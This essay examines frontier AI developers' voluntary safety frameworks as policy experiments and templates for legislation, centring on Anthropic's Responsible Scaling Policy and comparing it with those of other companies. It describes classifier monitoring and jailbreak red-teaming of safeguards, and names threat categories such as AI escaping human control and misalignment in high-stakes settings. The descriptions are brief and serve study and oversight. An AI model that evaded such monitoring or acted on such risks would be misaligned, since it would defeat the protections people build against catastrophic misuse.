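# Voluntary AI safety frameworks as policy experiments and models for law

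## The case for trying safety frameworks before writing rules

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, publishes how it will test those models for severe dangers and what protections it will add as they grow more capable. The dangers are mostly large-scale ones: help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, although no law required it. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea, was still called ARC Evals in 2023.

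One argument for voluntary safety frameworks is that they force a company to prepare. Another, which matters more to lawmakers, is that companies and governments can use them to learn which tests and safeguards work before any of them are written into law.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place, and it holds back release or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, analysed one example in detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

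Karnofsky's "if" is a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. A model reaches it when it can advise a malicious person so well that this person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky had in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise; "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. The "then" sets two conditions. The company may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It may store the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A company that can't meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor store it.

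Testing directly whether a model has reached the threshold is out of the question, because it would mean giving novices the model and waiting to see whether they released a weapon. Karnofsky listed substitutes. Volunteers could attempt comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. A human expert could play the part of a future model over a chat program, which would show where novices get stuck. Or testers could ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, as most tests did in 2024. A low score on these questions is reassuring, because a model that fails an easy task presumably can't do the hard one, but a high score is only weak evidence that it can. Some companies therefore leave a buffer and act before a model reaches the threshold. Testers also have to work hard to draw out a model's best performance, because a different prompt or an extra tool may reveal an ability that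 the first attempt missed.

Deployment safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask, and trying to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. A "red team" then attacks these defences, and the company considers them sufficient only if the attacks fail. Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them, including the board, the staff, and perhaps an outside auditor.

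The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, points to a further, easily overlooked threshold. Once a model has a dangerous capability and the company has added safeguards, somebody must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies word this test loosely. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

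METR found that all twelve frameworks it reviewed had deployment safeguards, accountability provisions and a procedure for updates, but only nine had capability thresholds and only eight had conditions for halting development. Three of the frameworks therefore don't properly define the capabilities that would trigger their commitments.

### From pledges to the first laws

Looser promises came before if-then commitments. In 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by a number of AI companies. In September of that year, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* noted that these included a promise to test models for the ability to replicate themselves. A promise to test doesn't specify what the company will do if the result is bad, and the if-then form was meant to close that gap.

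Anthropic's policy appeared the same month. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter requirements at each higher level. OpenAI followed late in 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta", which scored models from low to critical in four categories of risk and barred deployment of any model that still scored above medium after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came in 2024. It named critical capability levels but let the company choose the matching safeguards case by case, so its commitments about what to do when a model reached a threshold were much weaker than those in the other two frameworks.

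In May 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to take advice on those thresholds from trusted parties such as their home governments, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. They also promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a full framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two with something narrower, IBM and Samsung.

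The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53, both from 2025, draw on the structure of companies' voluntary safety frameworks. The Californian law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, about two years after a company first published one, in September 2023.

### The testbed argument

METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary policies could "provide a testbed for processes and techniques" that later rules would need. It expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Outsiders would then compare and criticize these policies, while the developers ran the tests and worked out many practical details. This would produce field-tested practices and people with experience carrying them out, whom others could hire. Such people matter because a regulator who wants to check a company's test for bioweapons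 risks needs somebody who has run one. METR did not expect regulators simply to copy the policies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers set for themselves.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, made the case at more length in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that frameworks give information about existing practices "that can inform or justify regulation". A framework has to show whether something works to inform regulation, but it can help justify regulation just by showing that a company already does it, because a legislator can then point to that company when others call the rule impossible. Christiano also expected frameworks to build momentum and experience. He said that he was not a policy expert and was relying on the impressions of people who were, and that he would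 have "significant reservations" if he thought frameworks made regulation harder.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called responsible scaling policies (RSPs) a prototype for regulation in his prepared remarks for the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He said governments should build testing and auditing regimes from the best elements of several companies' policies rather than write Anthropic's into law, because it was "almost certainly imperfect in a bunch of ways".

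In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky argued that good AI regulation would be very hard to design, so someone should make a first attempt, learn where it falls short and try again. He expected lawmakers to treat industry practice as "a minimum for regulation" if there was strong political support for going beyond what companies wanted. Without that support, he thought industry standards that at least included conditional pauses would still be a major gain.

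These statements make the same argument and come from one circle of people, so their agreement adds little weight to it. METR thanked both Christiano and Karnofsky for help with its post, and Amodei runs Anthropic. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

METR and Christiano, the first advocates of safety frameworks, made a weaker claim in 2023 than "try first, legislate later" and did not ask governments to wait. Christiano thought the risk was large enough that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer introduced the idea of a sequence a year later. It sketched one to two years in which more institutions would publish commitments, followed by formal standards and outside audits, with regulation conceivable after "two or so years". Karnofsky thought it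 was probably too early in 2024 to require particular if-then commitments by law.

### Experiments and templates

A policy experiment is a policy tried in a way that lets others learn from the result. It needs variation, observable results, and someone to compare them. A template is a text or structure that later rule-writers copy or adapt. A framework can be both. A legislature that copied the headings of Anthropic's policy a week after it appeared would have used it as a template without learning anything from how it worked in practice. Lawmakers can also learn from a trial without the statute showing it, as when they leave out a threshold because trials showed that no one could measure it. A close likeness between a statute and a framework therefore shows only that the framework served as a template. Evidence of an experiment would be a provision that lawmakers added, changed or dropped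 because of what happened when a company tried it.

Evidence about the safeguards arrives slowly because the frameworks take an if-then form. Companies can run the tests from the first day, but the safeguards get a real trial only when a model comes near a threshold. In November 2023 Amodei placed current models at Anthropic's second safety level, below the level that requires protections against catastrophic misuse. When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in 2024, it said the risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models". Anyone drafting a law from these documents at that point had some evidence about how the tests worked but only plans for the strongest safeguards.

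### Floor or ceiling

Simeon Campos, a sharp early critic who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, complained in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies named dangerous capabilities but never the probability of harm. Anthropic had written that a model at its third safety level was "unlikely" to be able to persist on its own in the real world, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, holds reactor designs to a theoretical core-damage frequency of one in 10,000 years. Without a number, Campos argued, no one can tell whether a company has met its own requirement or whether the requirement was reasonable.

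Campos also objected to a clause METR had offered developers, which let a company continue past its limits if less careful rivals were racing ahead. He called it the "white knight clause" and thought it made the commitment meaningless, since every company considers itself one of the good ones. He worried most that companies would push a weak framework, policymakers would struggle to tell it from a strong one, and the result would be "locking in regulation a bad framework". He wanted developers to state in their frameworks that governments should not adopt them as public policy, and to start from existing risk-management standards, though he admitted that experts from other industries consider those standards extremely weak.

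A related fear is that governments will require no more than companies already do. Karnofsky himself raised the concern that they might hold off on regulating, or write the companies' policies into law and stop there. Commenters on Christiano's essay were blunter and spoke of safety-washing and regulatory capture.

Christiano answered that voluntary action is no substitute for regulation, because not every company will adopt a framework, oversight will be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than developers are likely to volunteer. He welcomed criticism of particular frameworks partly because it could show policymakers where the law had to go further. METR added a similar disclaimer to its own post in October 2023, after readers complained. These statements show what the advocates wanted, but they are much weaker as predictions. Lawmakers decide whether a voluntary practice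 becomes a floor or a ceiling for regulation, and according to Karnofsky, their choice depends on political support. Where support is weak, the practice becomes both, and the law requires only what companies already do.

### Four premises

As a reason to try frameworks before legislating, the argument needs four things to be true.

Frameworks must produce usable knowledge. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky compared them to a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for a rough first version that a company releases to learn from. He suggested that critics look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. Anthropic does well on frequency, with eight dated versions of its RSP between September 2023 and May 2026 listed in METR's *Published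 company policies*. But the number of versions doesn't show why a company rewrote its policy, which may be because a test proved useless or because a promise proved burdensome.

The people who write the rules must then use that knowledge. Amodei describes governments picking the best elements from each company, which would work only if officials can tell which elements are best and companies show them enough to judge.

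Waiting for the knowledge must also do less harm than acting without it. Karnofsky noted that premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but that delay could mean tolerating high risk, and mature risk management might take decades. Solid evidence about some dangers may not exist until the dangerous models do. The harm from waiting depends largely on the alternative. Christiano had mostly argued for voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action. Waiting does almost no harm there, because no law is on offer, but it has a real downside when a legislature is ready to act.

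Early models must also stay open to correction after they enter law, and Karnofsky himself gave reasons to doubt that they would. A company can revise its framework as often as it likes, but every change to a statute is a new political battle, and an agency is hard to dismantle once it has its powers. He proposed ways around this: laws that require published practices with certain broad qualities, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to companies; expert government institutes with limited powers; and liability rules that leave the final judgment to courts. Campos doubted that there was time. He asked for evidence of any field that had substantially raised its ambitions within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades, "crashes after crashes". One reader replied, without citing an industry example, that putting RSPs into law early would make better rules easier to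 pass later, since AI's growing economic importance would keep reopening the question.

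## What Anthropic's policy showed about thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic's RSP has been in force longer than any other safety framework, so it is the obvious place to look for results. The ninth version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic often explains what it changed and why in a changelog. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has commercial reasons to call its safeguards a success and its abandoned promises unworkable. Outside reviewers, chiefly METR, have examined parts of the record.

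### The levels of 2023 and their first revisions

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) covered only catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic defined AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), for the models of the day, and ASL-3, the next level up, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet say what would protect models several generations away.

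Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the test results would help persuade competitors and governments to act. By the time the highest levels came into play, it hoped governments would be helping with protections that no company could build alone, since those levels made sense only with that help.

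In the policy's first year, Anthropic learned mostly about testing. The original policy required testers to repeat their evaluations every three months and keep a sixfold margin of scale between a tested model and the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. It explained in the changelog, now part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that the three-month interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody understood scaling well enough to say how large the margin should be. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

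Anthropic changed a threshold at the same time. A model's ability to replicate and survive on its own had been a trigger for ASL-3. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, didn't warrant such heavy protection, and made it a prompt for further testing instead.

These findings are dull but useful. Anthropic wrote a rule, tried to follow it, found what was wrong with it and publicly explained why. If a legislature had copied the three-month interval into law in 2023, it would have forced developers to rush their testing.

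Anthropic left the upper levels mostly undefined. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups.

### Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, the first time the "then" half of its if-then commitments had to work in practice. The safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting a model's help with chemical or biological weapons.

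The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan what a user types and what the main model writes back. Anthropic had described the system in October 2024 as having four layers. Access controls let vetted users, such as safety testers, work with looser filters. The classifiers block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Slower monitoring runs afterwards, in which a model that needs little computing power scans widely and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. When somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filters, staff retrain the classifiers to block it.

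Anthropic says that it could do all this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It published no figures with that claim, so the claim is little help to an official estimating what the same duty would cost a smaller developer. Some other companies have since built similar filters for biological weapons, which is better evidence that the costs are reasonable.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 to work on the policy, says that building a good classifier was only part of the effort. Engineers had to fit it into the systems that serve customers and keep it fast and inexpensive to run. Other staff handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests, ruled on exemptions, and made sure that partners who sell access to Claude ran the same filters. He thinks the company would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the RSP,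 although he is unsure that the result was worth all the effort. Nobody can check his claim about the RSP, and he has a stake in it, but it is plausible because dozens of people with other priorities had to cooperate, and a published requirement gave them a reason to.

The filters' effectiveness is harder to judge. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that it built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with outside hackers it had paid to find jailbreaks between April and September 2026. In October, ahead of its January 2027 target, the company judged that it had met its goal of matching or beating the hackers. The August 2026 edition of the risk assessments that Anthropic now publishes every few months was less favorable. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post about the 186-page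 assessment, the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and now judged the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be higher than it had reported, though still low. The gap suggests that a law requiring companies to install filters should also require them to check that the filters are running.

The other half of ASL-3, protecting the model weights from theft, is weaker evidence of feasibility because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it declared the standard met. On May 14, 2025, it amended the standard so that it no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic argued, and may well be right, that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak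 makes possible more readily than a theft does.

### Ambiguous thresholds

The RSP's designers expected that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would have proof. This didn't happen in biology. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But as Karnofsky had noted in 2024, high scores on such tests are only weak evidence of real danger.

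Anthropic sought better evidence by supporting a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material. It reported that the results "remain ambiguous", but did not give the number of participants or their success rates. Timing is part of the problem, because such a study takes so long that developers have released more powerful models by the time it ends. Its result then describes a model that is no longer the main concern. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It had already switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

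The threshold for automated AI research has been harder still. Until 2026 Anthropic had two such thresholds, and a model would reach the lower one if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model could not, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both thresholds with a single one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

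Readers then asked what "progress" referred to. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in the overall capabilities of AI systems, because doubling researchers' productivity needn't double the rate of progress. Version 3.4 gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. The baseline is the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the speed-up. In July the company added that the threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed constant. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

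In November 2026 several parties tried to apply this wording within a single week. On November 5, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A day later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the review, concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 9 Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10 it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*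 (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic's two statements don't contradict each other, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of research. A court would still have had difficulty deciding whether the threshold had been crossed on November 9.

Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published record either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

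### Security beyond one company's reach

Anthropic envisioned that its highest levels would protect against the intelligence services of major states. It now says this may be impossible without collective action, and cites a report on model weight security by the research institute RAND. SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that achieving it would require help from the national security community.

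The RAND sentence that Anthropic quotes is about SL5, RAND's top security level, and doesn't show that SL4, one level below, is out of reach. The researchers Williams and Freund compared Anthropic's old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. The old ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4, and Anthropic turned that standard from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry.

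Anthropic's leaders thought it fairly likely that models would reach the higher thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the weights against states by then unless the company paused, possibly for years, or restricted its products so much that the effect would be similar. The obstacle is therefore partly technical and partly the wish to keep pace with competitors. A law can do little about the technical part, but it can remove the competitive part by binding every developer at once. Anthropic's finding about weapons filters comes from running them, whereas its finding about the top levels is a well-informed forecast rather than the result of a failed attempt to meet the standard.

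### The pressure not to cross

The old policy implied that Anthropic would halt training and deployment if a model crossed a high threshold before its safeguards were ready. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, argues that this distorted the company's assessments. Declaring the threshold crossed would have badly damaged the company. Because the evidence was ambiguous, it would have persuaded few outsiders, and competitors would have carried on. Everyone involved therefore had a reason to find that the model fell just short, or that the safeguards were nearly good enough. He says he felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

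This is an insider's testimony, and no one has identified a particular test result that the pressure distorted. It is awkward for Anthropic but also convenient, because it is a reason for dropping the promise to pause. Still, the pressure can distort judgments whether or not the people involved are honest. When a judgment is uncertain and one answer would cost the person making it a fortune, that person will tend to choose the other answer.

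In November, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, nine months after it stopped tying such a finding to a general promise to pause. This fits the account, but it is one case, and Anthropic made the declaration in a prospectus for a stock market listing, where companies have strong legal reasons to disclose risks.

A statute built on capability thresholds would have the same problem and probably worsen it, because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could bring legal penalties on top of the delay. The obvious remedy is to take the decision away from the developer. Anthropic itself suggests in version 3.4 of its policy that third parties should determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate.

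An outside judge would face the same ambiguity, however, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. If it had waited for proof that the risk was high, it would still have been waiting in February 2026. A law that requires safeguards only after someone proves a model is dangerous might never apply in time. If the developer must instead show that its model is safe, the law will restrict some harmless models. That is tolerable when the safeguard is a filter on a few topics, but much harder to defend when it is a halt to development. Lawmakers could also increase duties in smaller steps, so that no single finding burdens a company so much that it will fight the finding.

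### Version 3.0, repair or retreat

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic removed that promise in the rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. It instead promised to maintain the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, and listed the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

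Anthropic also took on new duties to publish. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which Anthropic publicly grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. (Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for its legal obligations.) In an appendix, it still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

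Anthropic's risk reports have already given outsiders conclusions to dispute. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that this section of the first report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Companies seldom invite such criticism, but the terms of review still favour Anthropic. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August edition for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the company could veto or redact their text, though it made no redactions. The policy requires external review only when a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic separate from its board, requests it.

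Anthropic and Karnofsky present the rewrite as learning from a flawed design. They say the old promises rested on guesses about what would make risk low in the abstract, and that goals a company can actually reach will get more safety work done. Critics say Anthropic dropped a promise shortly before it would have had to keep it, and some complained that it had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The promise had always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. A year later, in a footnote, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

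Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but came to favour it mildly. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness. But they had never expected the company to pause. If it had kept the promise and used the escape clause, it would have had a strong incentive to argue that it was adding little to the danger. They prefer an open admission, along with the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, though they note that Anthropic still largely grades "its own homework". They also think it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They argue that if the real obstacle is that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

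Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different provisions. Anthropic rewrote its testing rules and thresholds because of what happened when staff tried to use them, which is what a policy experiment should produce. It never tested its promise to pause. The company dropped that promise because it predicted that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and it conceded in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The prediction may be correct, but lawmakers shouldn't treat it as a result of the experiment.

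At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and asked for legislation to set speed limits. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that even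 the standard Anthropic holds up to its rivals is "woefully inadequate". A frontier developer can evidently slow down by itself for six weeks, which Amodei considers a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and it can end the delay whenever it likes.

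## Whether differing company frameworks amount to an experiment

Anthropic's record shows what one company learned from its own rules, but not whether different rules would have worked better. If the companies' frameworks differ in ways that matter, lawmakers could compare the results and keep the best parts, as Amodei proposed.

A dozen company frameworks amount to an experiment only if their designs differ in substance and each produces a measurable result. Conditions must be similar enough that a better result reflects a better design, not an easier test or a weaker model. Companies must also report their results, including the bad ones, and somebody must compare them.

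### The same points, company by company

METR's December 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks is the most systematic. Besides counting thresholds and halting conditions, it found that eleven companies planned to protect model weights, nine said when or how often they would test, and seven intended to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. These counts don't measure how good each element is. They have also become outdated quickly, because at least six of the twelve companies have since issued new texts.

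The newest frameworks include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and one that xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, put into effect in June. OpenAI now has two documents. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it keeps the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to set out its own approach, which can go beyond the law.

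| Company | Risks covered | Lowest severe threshold for biological weapons | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Maintains its ASL-3 protections or stronger ones |
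| OpenAI (legal framework) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Deploys only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| Google DeepMind (risks and threshold from version 3.0) | The same weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Applies a security standard somewhat above RAND's level 2 (version 3.1) |
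| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | The model could substantially contribute to small groups of low or moderate skill mastering complex chemical or biological work | Deploys only once safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| xAI | The same four as OpenAI | No stated level of ability | Trains models to refuse, and applies heightened safeguards when a user's prompt shows intent to develop such weapons |

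Four of the five companies describe nearly the same event, in which somebody without specialist training gets enough help to produce a known weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta add a higher threshold for experts who create a new one. Microsoft and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, used the same two ideas in the versions METR quoted. This agreement is partly deliberate. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an "emerging industry consensus" among the forum's members on a core threshold. The consensus may well be right, but the frameworks vary too little to show whether another kind of threshold would work better.

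Where a framework names who makes the final decision, it names people inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that competitors' models pose anyway. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under that officer, can approve a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. xAI names no person or body that decides on release.

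The companies differ more on outside review. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and plans a roughly annual outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. It says it is approaching external review "as an experiment". OpenAI counts third-party evaluations among its evidence, and Meta consults outside experts "where appropriate". xAI uses outside audits for security but does not provide for outside review of its risk assessments.

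### Copies and real differences

Most of the designs have a common source. OpenAI acknowledges drawing on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies. METR has since released its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) into the public domain, so any company can copy its wording. METR based the example mainly on the EU Code of Practice and partly on its own comparison of existing frameworks.

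xAI's June framework looks like a plain case of copying. Two consecutive sentences on how xAI judges the remaining risk match OpenAI's May text word for word. In one of them xAI says that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document has such tiers, and xAI's has none. xAI's definition of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also matches Google DeepMind's. Both companies may have borrowed the sentences from some third document, but that would hardly make the designs more independent.

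This matters because METR had singled out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks, and in its previous framework xAI (2025) still said that it outlined quantitative thresholds. The June text contains no such numbers and no explanation for their removal. xAI may have found them useless or merely inconvenient, and a lawmaker considering numerical thresholds would want to know which.

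Some differences between company frameworks are real, as their treatment of cybersecurity shows. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model at that level. Meta's framework includes a comparable scenario, in which a model cheaply finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more. Anthropic's current policy has no separate cybersecurity threshold, so the same ability wouldn't by itself trigger a safeguard under it.

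Meta and Google DeepMind have also changed when their safeguards apply. Under Meta's first framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The test is now generally whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one, which is a lower threshold. But Meta also dropped an explicit promise to stop development if it couldn't mitigate a critical risk, and now says it will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which call for an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Comparing an early trigger with a late one could be informative if the companies reported how often each trigger fired and whether it fired correctly.

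### How much variety is worth

The legal scholar Yair Listokin made the general case for variety in *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008). A government that can reverse a policy can keep it if it works and repeal it if it doesn't, so an uncertain policy may be worth trying even if a familiar one has a somewhat better expected result. The argument depends on somebody being able to see the result and undo the choice. It therefore suits a new testing method or risk report format much better than weak protection of model weights, because a company can't recall weights once they have been stolen.

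Suppose 12 companies design their frameworks independently, and the quality of the designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 10 points. The best of the 12 would on average be about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so a lawmaker who could recognize it would gain about 16 points over the average design. Copying between companies and poor measurement of quality would both reduce this gain.

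Now suppose the designs all copy one earlier design. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 100. If four fifths of it comes from features that all 12 designs share, those features make every design better or worse together, so the lawmaker gains nothing from that part of the variance by choosing among the designs. The remaining variance is 20, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5. Multiplying that by 1.63 gives a gain of about 7 points.

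In practice the lawmaker has only scores to judge quality by. Suppose that only a tenth of the remaining variance in those scores reflects true quality, and the rest comes from differences in test difficulty, grader generosity and luck. If the true variance is 20, the variance of the scores is 200 and their standard deviation is about 14. The top scorer will appear to beat the average by about 23 points, but on average only a tenth of that lead is real, so the gain falls to about 2 points.

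These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they suggest that better measurement would help more than another dozen frameworks. Having 24 companies instead of 12 would raise the gain only from about 2.3 points to 2.8. With 12 companies, the gain would rise to about 5 if half the variance in the scores reflected true quality instead of a tenth. Lawmakers can also combine the best parts of several frameworks, which might gain them more than choosing a single winner, but only if they can tell which parts are good.

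In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), the law and economics scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman also gave a reason to expect too few real experiments. She questioned the popular idea that American states are natural laboratories for policy. A politician who tries something risky is blamed if it fails, while other states can wait and copy it if it works, so each politician has a reason to let someone else go first.

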